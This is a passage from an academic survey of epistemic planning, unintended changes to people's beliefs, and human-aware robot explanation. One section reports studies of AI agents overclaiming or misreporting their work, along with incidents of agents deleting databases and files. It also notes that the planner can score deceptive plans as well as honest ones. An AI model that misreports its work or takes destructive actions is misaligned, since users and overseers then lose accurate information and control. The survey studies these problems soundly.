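Klassen and colleagues rightly offer these experiments as a proof of concept. The planner found plans that took account of many beliefs at once, using software not designed for the purpose. No people took part, and the agents in Corridor and Grapevine believe or reject announcements according to fixed rules, so the results do not show how well the method would work with Alice or Bob.

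### Plans that satisfy the formula but not the person

A truth preference is satisfied when a person's beliefs agree with the robot's, even if the robot is wrong. Suppose the robot has misread a camera image and believes that the cup is in the dishwasher, while Alice correctly believes that it is on the kitchen table. The preference is unsatisfied until the robot tells Alice that the cup is in the dishwasher and she believes it, which raises the score by 3. A mistaken robot would therefore spread its mistake, and it would put more effort into doing so the more weight the designer gave to truth. Making the robot less likely to announce things it is unsure of would help, but RP-MEP cannot express this because it has no degrees of belief.

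A planner can make a person's belief agree with the facts either by informing her or by changing the facts to fit what she believes. Sometimes changing the facts is the better option, as when the robot puts the plates back in the cupboard where their owner expects them. But suppose Alice thinks there is no milk left, when there is half a bottle in the fridge. The robot could tell her about it or pour it down the sink. Both plans leave her with a true belief about the milk, so they get the same score. To rule out pouring it away, the designer would need a separate ontic preference (one about the physical state of the world) for keeping the milk.

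The wording of Bob's preference in the cup example leaves a similar gap. The formal language represents Bob not knowing the cup's new place as Bob considering it possible that the cup is not in the kitchen. This holds if the robot tells him nothing, but also if it tells him the cup is in the bedroom. A plan in which the robot tells Alice the truth and lies to Bob therefore scores 5, the same as one in which it tells Alice the truth and says nothing to Bob.

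Only the final state counts towards the score. The robot could announce the cup's new place to both of them and then tell Bob privately that it has moved the cup again. If Bob believes whatever he heard last, as the agents in Corridor do, this plan also scores 5. This hardly matters for a cup, but someone who wants to keep her new bank password secret would not accept a plan in which Bob learns it and later comes to believe that it has changed, because he could have used it in the meantime. Planning researchers have also studied preferences about the whole course of a plan, but Klassen and colleagues chose the simpler definition. It also ignores the plan's length, so one more satisfied preference would justify any number of extra steps, though a designer could penalise ordinary actions as well.

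The method does not favour informing people over misleading them. The experiments used the same program to maximise true beliefs and to maximise misconceptions, and in Grapevine-8-8 it achieved 60 true beliefs and 52 misconceptions. In Muise and colleagues' action descriptions, an honest announcement differs from a possibly dishonest one only in having the precondition that the speaker believes what she announces. A designer who wanted an honest robot could give it only announcements with this precondition, which would rule out the lie to Bob but not the milk or dishwasher cases.

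Finally, belief here is all or nothing. Suppose Bob has heard a clatter and is 62% sure that the cup is in the kitchen. He considers it possible that the cup is somewhere else, so the preference for his not knowing is fully satisfied, even though he would look in the kitchen first. *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (Wang, 2026) proposes a logic that can represent such cases. One of its operators means that an agent gives a probability of at least η to a particular value of something, such as the cup's location. Wang requires η to be greater than one half, so at most one value can qualify. With η at 0.6, Bob would count as having settled on the kitchen. If he gave 42% to the kitchen, 37% to the bedroom and 21% to the hall, he would not have settled on any location. The value need not be correct, so the operator covers belief, not knowledge. Someone would still have to build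 a planner for this logic.

### How hard the search is

RP-MEP's restrictions are severe, but Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that planning about beliefs without restrictions is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every such problem, whether a plan exists. According to *Reasoning About Knowledge on Regular Expressions is 2EXPTIME-complete* (2025), this is true even with two agents.

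An ordinary planning problem with *n* yes-or-no facts has at most 2ⁿ states, so a program could in principle try them all and report that no plan exists. When states consist of possible worlds, there may be infinitely many states. After an action that people observe differently, each new world combines an old world with an event that may have taken place in it, so the number of worlds can multiply with every step. Two worlds may contain the same physical facts and still differ in what people believe about each other's beliefs. A program that has searched for a long time without finding a plan may therefore not have searched far enough.

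One remedy is to limit how deeply the planner reasons about beliefs. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) keeps the states small by merging all worlds that no statement up to a depth of *b* can distinguish. Its algorithm finds a plan whenever one exists that needs reasoning no deeper than *b*. The problem is complete for the class (b + 1)-EXPTIME, so with *b* = 1 the worst-case time grows as an exponential of an exponential of the problem's size, and each further level adds another exponential. A program can raise *b* step by step until it finds a plan, but it will never stop if there is no plan.

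RP-MEP also cannot handle "or", but it is much faster on problems that do not need it. Muise and colleagues compared it with EFP 2.0, a planner that works with possible worlds and can handle "or". On a Grapevine problem with four agents, four goal conditions and a nesting depth of 1, RP-MEP took 0.47 seconds and EFP 2.0 took 2,698 seconds, or 100 seconds after the irrelevant facts were removed by hand. With eight goal conditions, RP-MEP took 0.46 seconds and EFP 2.0 did not finish within an hour. RP-MEP's advantage depends on shallow nesting, because greater depth slows it down but has little effect on EFP 2.0.

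More recent planners have not removed this trade-off. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, still say that the few planners without restrictions often need too much computation to be practical. They rebuilt EFP and trained a neural network to estimate how many steps separate a state from the goal, so that the planner could try the states that seemed closest first. On test problems from the same domains as the training problems, the planner typically examined 64 states, compared with 242 for an unguided search. It was no faster, at about 1.0 seconds against 0.9, and it solved 59 of the 66 problems, compared with 61 for the unguided search. Briglia and colleagues attribute the lack of speed to their implementation, which evaluates states one at a time instead of in batches. They do not expect batching to reduce the number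 of states examined, so any gain would come from spending less time on each.

Another approach is to calculate beliefs from what people have seen. In the "justified perspective" model of Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2023), an agent believes that a thing is still as she last saw it, unless she can now see otherwise. The owner of the plates, for example, believes they are still by the window, where she last saw them. To work out what Alice thinks Bob believes, the program applies the same rule to the events Alice saw, without needing a separate fact for each nested belief. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) extends the model to the beliefs of groups. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (2024) questions the rule that unseen things stay the same, since someone who leaves a bath running expects the water to rise. It proposes a version that predicts changes.

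Translation into ordinary planning is also still used. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents in a simulated home can keep track of what others know, uses it to check that its tasks can be solved. In one task, a bowl has to be on a table, and one agent has to know that another agent knows this, with only two messages allowed between them. *EnactToM* replaces each "knows" in the goal with an ordinary fact, then runs a standard planner to look for a solution.

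For a household robot, most preferences would be shallow, and the number of facts would probably be a bigger problem than the depth. A home with three people, 200 objects and 20 places to put them has 4,000 facts about which object is in which place. At a depth of 1, RP-MEP would need 56,000 statements to cover them, fewer than the 222,262 that exhausted the planner's memory. But a truth preference for every person and every fact or its negation would make 24,000 preferences, and the largest problem in Klassen and colleagues' experiments had 128. The designer would have to choose the beliefs that matter, or find a rule for choosing them.

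## Unintended changes to what people know or believe

One possible rule is for a robot to protect the beliefs that people will act on. The robot would estimate what a person will do after it finishes its task and how well that will turn out for her, so the designer would not have to list her beliefs. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues describe a method of this kind for reinforcement learning. They also argue that unintended changes of belief are a serious threat to AI safety that researchers have largely failed to acknowledge.

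### Three kinds of epistemic side effect

An *epistemic effect* is a change that a sequence of actions causes in what some agent knows or believes. It is an *epistemic side effect* if the acting system's objective did not explicitly specify it. The system need not intend or notice the change. Klassen and colleagues leave open what counts as an explicit specification in general, but most cases are clear, because a reward function that depends only on the physical state specifies no beliefs.

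A system can have epistemic side effects on itself. For example, a humanoid robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder no longer knows exactly where they are. But the important cases involve several agents who cannot see everything. If everyone could see the whole kitchen, moving the plates would not give anyone a false belief about where they are.

Some epistemic side effects are false beliefs. A system can cause one by saying something untrue, by doing something that onlookers misinterpret, or by changing the world when nobody is looking. Klassen and colleagues give the example of someone who secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge while another person still expects to have it after dinner.

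Other unintended changes leave people ignorant. In April 2026, according to the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups with a single command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some of the rental firms then could not find records of customers who were arriving to collect their cars. A system can also cause ignorance without deleting anything. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how agents that reorganise stores of knowledge could affect which parts people can still access.

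True beliefs can also do harm. Suppose Bob thinks that the mall is closed, and that it would be safe to go there if it were open. In fact it is open, but unsafe because of a pandemic. His virtual assistant tells him only that it is open, so he goes and gets infected. The assistant corrected his false belief that the mall was closed, which had been protecting him from his false belief that it was safe.

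Bob's case is consistent with Good's theorem, under which free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who updates correctly, because that expected utility is calculated from the person's own probabilities. By Bob's estimate, learning that the mall is open makes him better off because he can go shopping, but an assistant that knows about the pandemic can predict that he will be worse off. It would do better still to tell him both facts.

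### What AI agents tell users about their work

In 2023 these examples were mostly hypothetical. AI agents built on language models now do long tasks for users who may see little more than a final report, so a false report can easily leave a user with a false belief. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) discusses an agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. It proposes that agents summarise significant changes afterwards and announce some of them beforehand so that the user can intervene. This helps only if what the agent says is accurate, and several studies from 2026 found that it often is not.

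*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents tasks that required reading a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent wrote a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the unread files. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in runs where they overclaimed than in runs where they opened every file.

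*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims to have finished with the contents of the database they were working on. Among agents designed to signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, were cases of "false success", where the agent claimed to have completed the task. The rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%.

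*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined what such reports get wrong. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one the user's request was tracking. Of the unfaithful claims in the study, 235 (69.3%) overstated how far the agent had succeeded. This figure does not show how common unfaithful claims are among reports in general.

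In these three studies, researchers compared reports with facts but did not measure what users came to believe. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) comes closer because it analysed users' own accounts of failures. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had misdescribed its own actions, and in 213 (3.2%) it had misdescribed the state of its environment. One user found out only later that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. Users' complaints will miss any false beliefs that they have not yet discovered.

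### The argument that these effects are dangerous

Klassen and colleagues' safety argument has four premises:

1. Designers leave things out of objectives.
2. A system's actions change what people believe.
3. People choose what to do on the basis of their beliefs.
4. Beliefs are largely unobservable.

People act on their beliefs, so a system whose designers overlook those beliefs can cause harm through someone else's decision without breaking anything itself. Klassen and colleagues conclude that epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones, and harder to avoid or repair, because beliefs are hidden.

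The claim about objectives is hard to dispute. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) compares the side effects problem with the *frame problem*, an old puzzle in AI about how to list everything an action does not change. Including beliefs makes that list much longer, since every person can have a belief about every physical fact.

The claim that a system's actions change beliefs is also almost trivially true. Anyone who watches a robot cross the room forms a belief about where it is. Nearly all such changes are harmless, so the argument must include a way to identify the ones that matter.

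A false belief does harm only if it affects a choice that someone has yet to make. In a 2023 talk on this work by Klassen and colleagues, McIlraith describes a driver whose passenger tells her to turn right. The driver assumes that the passenger has checked for cyclists, turns and kills one. In *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), a workshop paper that preceded the main one, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith write that false beliefs have already come close to causing the use of nuclear weapons. These examples show that a false belief can be catastrophic, but not how often an AI system's unintended effects would affect such a decision. Most household errors do little harm by comparison. The woman whose plates have moved, for example, opens the wrong cupboard, sees that they are gone and looks in the other one.

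The claim that beliefs are unobservable needs some qualification, because a robot can ask the woman where she thinks her plates are. But she cannot tell it which of her beliefs are false, so somebody has to compare her answers with the facts. Physical side effects can also be hidden. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) lists as an open question how an agent can learn to avoid side effects when it cannot observe everything. Still, recent work on agents supports the idea that false beliefs are hard to detect from the outside. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that judges who assessed the agents' runs took a confident closing message as evidence of success. Checking the database, whose state counts as a physical fact here, was more reliable.

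The conclusion compares two kinds of harm, and an incident from September 2026 helps show the difference. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, an AI coding agent deleted about 48,000 of a developer's working files in less than two minutes, then told him to stop and read what it had done. The account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If it is accurate, the physical damage was severe, but the developer was not left believing his files were safe. An agent that claims to have reviewed a file it never read does no physical damage. The user could fix this in a minute by asking for another review, but he doesn't know he needs one.

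A false belief is therefore often easier to repair than a broken object, but harder to notice. Klassen and colleagues' conclusion is plausible for epistemic side effects that stay hidden until someone makes an important decision. It is less convincing as a general ranking, since some physical damage is permanent even if people discover it quickly. Physical damage and false beliefs can also occur together. For example, a deletion is worse if the agent reports it as a success than if the agent admits it.

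### Counting what the person can still do

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to deal with physical side effects. When the robot finishes its task, it receives an extra reward that depends on how much reward other agents can expect from the state it leaves behind. If it has broken something other agents need, the extra reward is lower. All the agents in this setting can see the whole environment.

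*Epistemic Side Effects* considers a robot that acts first and can see the whole environment, followed by one human who can see only part of it. She may do badly because the robot has changed something physical, or because she no longer knows something she needs to know. The robot cannot measure the second effect with a state-value function V(s).

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show what goes wrong. To calculate V(s), one needs to know how likely she is to take each action *a* in the state *s*. Her policy π chooses actions on the basis of her history *h*, so one would have to average over the histories that could have come before *s*:

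Pr(a | s) = Σₕ Pr(h | s) π(a; h)

But Pr(h | s) is not well defined, because the same state could occur after three steps or thirty, and there is no single probability distribution over histories of every length. Fixing the time step would solve this. Baisero and Amato also prove that even when V(s) is well defined, it is generally a biased estimate of what an agent with a particular history can expect.

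Suppose the plates are now by the sink. A woman who saw the robot move them needs 5 steps to fetch one, and a woman who didn't needs 12, because she goes to the window first. If each step subtracts 1 point, their values are −5 and −12. If the two histories are equally likely, the average is −8.5, which is wrong for both women. A robot that uses this average also has no reason to let a woman watch, since the plates end up in the same place either way.

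The two-argument function V(h, s), known as the history-state value function, keeps the two cases apart. Klassen and colleagues use it to define a new reward r′ for the robot. At every step except the last,

r′ = α₁ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

and at the last step,

r′ = α₁ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + γ α₂ E[V(h, sₜ₊₁)].

- r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the robot's ordinary reward for its own task.
- V(h, sₜ₊₁) is what the human can expect from the state in which the robot stops, given what she has observed of the robot's work. If she observed nothing, *h* is empty.
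- E is an average over the value functions that she might have, weighted by how likely the robot considers each one. The robot may not know what she wants or how she will go about getting it.
- γ is the discount factor.
- α₁ and α₂ are weights, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call "caring coefficients". If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the robot cares only about its own task. If α₁ is 0, it ignores its own reward.

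The designer can give different people different weights, or replace the average with the worst case so that the robot guards against rare disasters. The robot could avoid a low final reward by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove for their version that this is never optimal if γ is 1, every step lowers the robot's total reward, and the robot has some policy that is certain to finish.

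### Limiting the reward for helping

With this reward, the robot gains by making the human better off than she was before, as well as by not harming her. A designer may not want a cooking robot to rearrange the house in the hope of being useful. Klassen and colleagues therefore suggest an optional cap, which replaces E[V(h, sₜ₊₁)] with

min( E[V(h, sₜ₊₁)], E[V(⟨⟩, s₀)] ).

Here s₀ is the robot's starting state and ⟨⟩ is the empty history, so the second term is what the human could have expected before the robot did anything. The robot loses reward if it leaves her worse off than that, but gains none for leaving her better off.

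The cap adapts an idea from Krakovna and colleagues, who compare the agent's results with a *reference state*. Their reference state is the one the environment would have reached if the agent had followed some default policy, such as doing nothing. In their example, a person is eating a meal, and an agent that earns reward for keeping future tasks possible has a reason to take the food away, because some of those tasks might involve the food. If the agent had done nothing, the person would have eaten the food anyway, so with their reference state the agent earns nothing by interfering. Using the starting state instead would bring the problem back, since the food was still there at the start. The choice of reference state makes no difference when the human waits for the robot to finish and nothing else changes in the meantime, but those conditions don't hold in a real home.

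The cap also applies to an average, so a gain in one case can offset a loss in another. Suppose the woman is equally likely to want a plate or a spoon, and a plan leaves her 2 points worse off if she wants a plate and 2 points better off if she wants a spoon. Her average is unchanged, so the robot pays no penalty. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had applied their cap to each possible value function before averaging, which would count an expected loss of 1 point here. They acknowledge that a robot using their method might still do some harm and then just enough good to balance it.

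With the cap, the robot also gets no reward for correcting a false belief that it did not cause. If the woman was already wrong about where her plates were before the robot started work, telling her would improve on her starting position, and the cap removes any reward for that.

### The kitchen experiments

Klassen and colleagues tested the method, without the cap, in a simulated kitchen with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The robot has to cook a meal and leave, and then the human comes in. She cannot see inside closed cupboards and has not watched the robot. In general, an agent loses 1 point for each action it performs.

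They compared the method with a robot that has only its ordinary reward, and with one that has the extra reward but assumes the human can see everything. Each entry in the table is the change in the human's total reward that the robot caused. An entry of −∞ means she could not complete her task.

| Robot | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reward, allowing for what the human cannot see | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
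| Ordinary reward only | −7 | 0 | −∞ | −10 | −8 |
| Extra reward, assuming the human sees everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |

In experiments A, B and C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both for cooking and can leave them in either cupboard. The human wants either the utensils or the dishes, and she looks first where they used to be.

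- **A.** She wants the dishes. The ordinary robot has left everything in the corner cupboard because that is quicker, so she has to search.
- **B.** She wants the utensils. They are still in the corner cupboard if the ordinary robot has been at work, so she loses nothing. The robot that assumes she sees everything has moved them to the right cupboard, where she could reach them in fewer steps if she knew about it.
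- **C.** She wants the dishes, but will look in only one cupboard. The robot does not know this about her. After the ordinary robot has moved the dishes, she never finds them.

In experiment D, the human cannot see that the floor is wet, but she can see a warning sign in the middle of the room. If the robot drives over the sign and knocks it down, she slips and loses 10 points. The robot using the new method goes around the sign and loses 2 points. The robot that assumes she sees everything knocks the sign down, because she would not need it if she could see the wet floor.

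Experiment E involves a harmful true belief. The right cupboard contains expired food that the human does not know about. If the robot leaves the door open, she correctly concludes that there is food there but cannot tell that it has expired. She loses 3 points going to eat it and another 5 getting sick. With the new method, the robot takes one extra step to close the door.

In Experiment A, the robot considers the human equally likely to want the dishes or the utensils. If it leaves everything in the corner cupboard, she will lose 7 points in one case and none in the other, an expected loss of 3.5. The weight α₂ is 4.01 and γ is 1, so this takes about 14 points off the robot's reward. The robot loses only 4 extra points by putting everything back where it was, so it does that.

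Any weight above about 1.14 would lead to the same choice between these two plans, but the comparison with the right cupboard is closer. With everything there, the human loses 1 point if she wants the utensils and nothing if she wants the dishes. Her expected loss is 0.5 points, or about 2 after weighting. The robot still put things back, so using the right cupboard cannot have saved it more than about 2 points. If it saved exactly 2, a weight slightly below 4 would have reversed the choice.

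The row of zeros is weaker evidence than it looks, because Klassen and colleagues wrote the human's possible policies by hand and designed the scenarios to illustrate the method. The kitchen is tiny, the outcome of every action is certain, and no people took part. In the workshop paper, they ticked a checklist box for findings that rest on strong assumptions, do not use leading-edge tasks or are highly sensitive to such settings. The comparison with the third robot is still informative, because that robot is designed with the same concern for the human and differs only in not accounting for what she cannot see. In D and E, it harms her as much as the ordinary robot does.

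### Beliefs that the reward never mentions

The robot in these experiments has no record of what the human believes. It has a set of value functions for people with various policies, and the human's beliefs matter only because they affect what she does. As Klassen and colleagues point out, the robot therefore has no reason to avoid causing a false belief that doesn't make her worse off.

Suppose the owner of the plates is going to eat out every night until she moves house, and a removal firm will pack her kitchen. The robot can then leave her with a false belief about the plates without losing any reward. Similarly, an AI agent might claim to have reviewed ten files when it has read only nine. If the tenth contains no errors, the user will do just as well as if the claim had been true. The agent would lose no reward, because V(h, s) depends on the actual state of the files, but the user might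 well object to the false claim.

The method also works poorly for tasks whose aim is to learn something. If the human comes into the kitchen only to find out where the scissors are, an ordinary reward on physical states cannot reflect whether she succeeded, just as it could not reflect whether Ruth knew her test result.

The reward also doesn't distinguish between protecting someone by informing her and protecting her by keeping her ignorant. In experiment E, the robot can only close the cupboard. If it could also tell the human that the food has expired, either action would prevent her from getting sick, and the robot would choose whichever took less effort. In the workshop paper, Klassen and colleagues raise a related worry about a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its reader.

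Outside a test kitchen, the robot would also need a way to obtain the value functions. The workshop paper suggests that it could sample possible reward functions, train a simulated human on each one, and estimate the value functions from the results. This assumes that the robot knows what the human can observe and has equivalent actions available. The simulated humans would also tend to act sensibly, so they might not include anyone like the woman in experiment C, who gives up after one cupboard.

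Later work has developed the concern for other agents more than the treatment of their beliefs. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) applies results from the earlier method for physical side effects to *pluralistic alignment*, the problem of serving many people with different values. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the term "theory of mind" in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. Their agent crosses a grid containing large vats that it can smash, and a person is sometimes trapped in one. The agent can also get stuck in a vat, and it uses that experience to estimate how bad the person's situation is. In an environment where the rescue required a detour, it freed the person in 99.7% of episodes, compared with 3.5% for an agent trained only to reach its destination. In the simplest environment,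 with nobody trapped, it left 99.2% of the vats intact. The agent could pass these tests of concern for someone's physical situation without representing anything the person believes.

Klassen and colleagues conclude that future methods should represent beliefs explicitly. A designer could then penalise a false belief whether or not it leads to a bad decision, and could give the human the task of finding something out. The planner from the previous section already does this for preferences, but the designer has to specify which beliefs matter. A value function can help identify some of them by showing which mistakes would leave a person worse off, but the system would have to learn in some other way which beliefs she cares about for their own sake.

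## Human-aware planning and the user's model of the machine

Some of the beliefs that matter to a person are about the machine itself, such as what it can do and why it is doing something. She relies on them when she decides whether to interrupt it, leave it alone or give it another job. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has built its version of human-aware planning around these beliefs. Kambhampati (2020), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, observes that AI's best-known successes came either far from people, as with the Mars rovers, or in contests against them, as with chess programs. He argues that machines meant to work alongside people need to take into account what those people think, including what they believe about the machine.

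### Three models

A *model* in this work is a whole planning problem: the initial facts, the goal, and the actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish three such models in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*.

- **Mᴿ** is the machine's own model of the task. It plans with this one.
- **Mᴴ** is the human's model of the task, including her goals and what she can do. The machine uses an estimate of it to help her or keep out of her way.
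- **Mᴿₕ** is the human's model of the machine, also known as her *mental model*. It covers what she takes the machine's abilities, goals and situation to be.

The machine has only estimates of the second and third models, and either estimate can be wrong. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, suggest that the designers of Tesla's early Autopilot misjudged what drivers could do, apparently expecting them to return to full alertness and take over whenever the system met something unforeseen.

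The third model matters even if the person only watches. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, use the example of a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. It may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before it drives, but an operator would not guess this by looking at it. To move a block, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm (which also lowers the torso), drives to the destination and puts the block down. The operator expects the same steps without the tuck.

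If every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4. That is the lowest possible cost in Mᴿ, but in the operator's mental model a plan costing 3 would do. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan looks wrong to her because

C(π, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ), but C(π, Mᴿₕ) > C\*(Mᴿₕ).

Chakraborti and colleagues call such a plan *inexplicable*. Their test assumes that the operator can find the optimal plan in her own model as well as the machine could.

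### Conforming to expectations or correcting them

The machine can deal with an inexplicable plan in two ways. One is to choose an *explicable plan*, which matches what the human expects. The plan must still reach the goal in Mᴿ, but its cost in Mᴿₕ should be as close as possible to C\*(Mᴿₕ). This usually makes the plan less efficient. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2018) includes a test problem in which a Mars rover has had a software update, but a watching Martian knows only its old routine. Once in position, the rover could take a photograph with one action. Matching the Martian's expectations would take six, because the rover would first have to collect and report on soil and rock samples. The Fetch robot can't do what the human expects, because it can't drive safely with its arm out.

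The other way is *model reconciliation*, in which the machine keeps its plan and changes the human's mental model until the plan is optimal in that model too. Its explanation, E, is a set of updates. Each update adds or removes one item, such as a fact about the starting state or a precondition of an action, and must agree with Mᴿ. The Fetch robot's explanation needs only one update, which adds the precondition that its arm must be tucked before it moves. The optimal plan in the operator's updated model then also has a cost of 4.

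An explanation is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the person's updated mental model. Telling her about every difference between the models would achieve this, but it could take a long time and include much that is irrelevant to the plan. Telling her only about the actions in the plan would be shorter, but might leave her thinking that a different plan was better. A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of updates that makes the plan optimal in her model.

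A program finds the updates by starting from Mᴿₕ, the user's model of the machine, changing one item at a time, and solving a planning problem after each change to check whether the plan is optimal. Ten differences between the models allow 1,024 combinations of updates, so the search can be slow. In one bartending problem, a version of this search that also chooses the plan took 19 seconds with two differences, 164 seconds with seven, and more than an hour and a half with ten.

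### How true information can overturn an explanation

After that single update, the operator still does not know that the torso has to be down before the robot moves, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The plan looks right to her anyway. Suppose a colleague now tells her, truthfully, that the robot must lower its torso before driving. The explanation no longer works, because as far as she knows, nothing in the plan lowers the torso. She expects the robot to topple and wonders why it has left out a step.

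A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest one that avoids this problem. The plan must be optimal in the updated model M̂, and must remain so whichever of the other differences she learns about later:

C(π, M′) = C\*(M′) for M̂ and for every M′ reached from M̂ by further true updates.

For the Fetch robot, it is enough to update the operator's model with two facts: moving requires a tucked arm, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. If she later hears that the torso must be down, she already knows that the plan lowers it.

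The difference matters most when one person sees many plans. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a minimally complete explanation of today's plan can invalidate the explanation of yesterday's. A monotonic explanation prevents this, but it may contain details that the person doesn't need yet.

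### A robot in a collapsed building

The group's standard example is a search-and-rescue robot inside a damaged building, with a human commander outside. Both start with the same floor plan. As the robot explores, it finds that rubble has blocked some passages and collapsed walls have opened others.

Suppose the direct corridor to a room takes 4 minutes and a second corridor takes 6, but rubble blocks both, so the robot takes a 9-minute detour. If it tells the commander only about the direct corridor, she will expect it to use the second one. If it tells her about both, the detour is the best route on her map too. These two truthful updates justify the plan, so she doesn't need to hear about rubble anywhere else. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a similar case in which reporting one blockage still leaves a roundabout route unexplained.

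The robot may also be able to choose a less surprising route. In a demonstration by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, a robot has to photograph something, but the route its commander expects is blocked. The route that takes the least work goes through a newly opened passage. To justify it, the robot has to tell the commander that two connections are now clear and one is blocked. It could instead clear some rubble and drive along a corridor on the old map. That takes more work, but the robot only has to explain that the expected route is blocked.

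Their planner, MEGA, chooses between such options. It considers only plans that are optimal in the mental model after the explanation, and picks the one with the lowest value of

|E| + α (C(π, Mᴿ) − C\*(Mᴿ)).

Here |E| is the number of updates, the bracket is the extra cost to the robot of not using its own best plan, and α is the weight on that extra cost. Suppose clearing the rubble adds 4 to the cost. The new passage then scores 3 and clearing the rubble scores 1 + 4α, so the robot clears the rubble if α is below 0.5. Even if α is 0, the robot has to give one update, because no plan can follow a blocked route.

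The formula accounts for the robot's radio bandwidth better than it accounts for the commander's attention. It counts every update the same, however hard the update is to take in, and Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off ignores the mental effort each option requires of her.

### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish explicability from two other terms researchers use for robots that are easy to understand. Behaviour is *legible* if it signals the robot's goal, and *predictable* if an observer can tell what the robot's next few actions will be.

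Suppose a robot is carrying a plate towards two side-by-side cupboards. A straight path would be explicable if its owner expected the shortest route, but for most of the way she couldn't tell which cupboard it was heading for. Swinging out to the left early on would make the robot's goal legible, but the longer path might puzzle someone who already knew where the plate was going. A robot that circled the table before every trip would soon become predictable, but its owner might never work out why it did so.

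### Studies with people

Chakraborti and colleagues (2018) first tested whether people would give explanations of this kind themselves. Students saw a robot's map and plan next to a teammate's out-of-date map. For 12 plans, they had to annotate the teammate's map to show that the plan was correct and the best available. Twelve participants could say as much as they liked, and they most often marked every difference between the maps. Ten others had to give only the information they thought necessary, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

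The study gives the theory modest support. Annotating a map already updates somebody's model, so the task steered participants towards the method. Most agreed that map updates were necessary, but they were less confident that the updates were sufficient, and many added explanations in their own words. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, by Chakraborti and colleagues, says participants found reconciliation "necessary and sufficient", which is a stronger claim than those answers justify.

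In a second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. On each of 12 maps, they decided whether the robot's plan was the best possible. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for getting an explanation. The table shows averages from 124 cases where the plan was the robot's own best, 40 where it was explicable, and 25 where it was a compromise between the two.

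| Plan | Updates needed | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own best | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | None | 16 |

Participants asked for explanations significantly less often when the plan was explicable, though its cost was almost three times that of the robot's best plan. Compromise plans shortened the explanation, but participants asked for one about as often as with the robot's best plan, since both looked suboptimal on their maps.

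Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already the best on their own map. The scoring encouraged this, because a right answer earned 70 points more than a wrong one and asking lost them only 5 points. Asking therefore made sense if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. The researchers had also threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting a plan that could not work. Another reason, according to Chakraborti and colleagues, is that people are not perfect planners and find it hard to check whether a route is optimal. That difficulty casts doubt on their assumption that a plan needs no explanation if it is optimal in the person's mental model.

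### The safety argument

People who understand how a machine behaves should be able to predict what it will do. They can then keep out of its way and treat a surprise as a sign that something may be wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a machine's estimate of what people want will never be exact, and that a conversation about its reasons gives people a chance to correct that estimate. They add that explanations can expose unexpected faults in systems trained on raw data, and that people need to be able to contest high-stakes decisions. People who know what a machine can and cannot do can also better judge when to trust it.

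All of this depends on the person's mental model being accurate. An explicable plan only has to match her expectations, which may be wrong.

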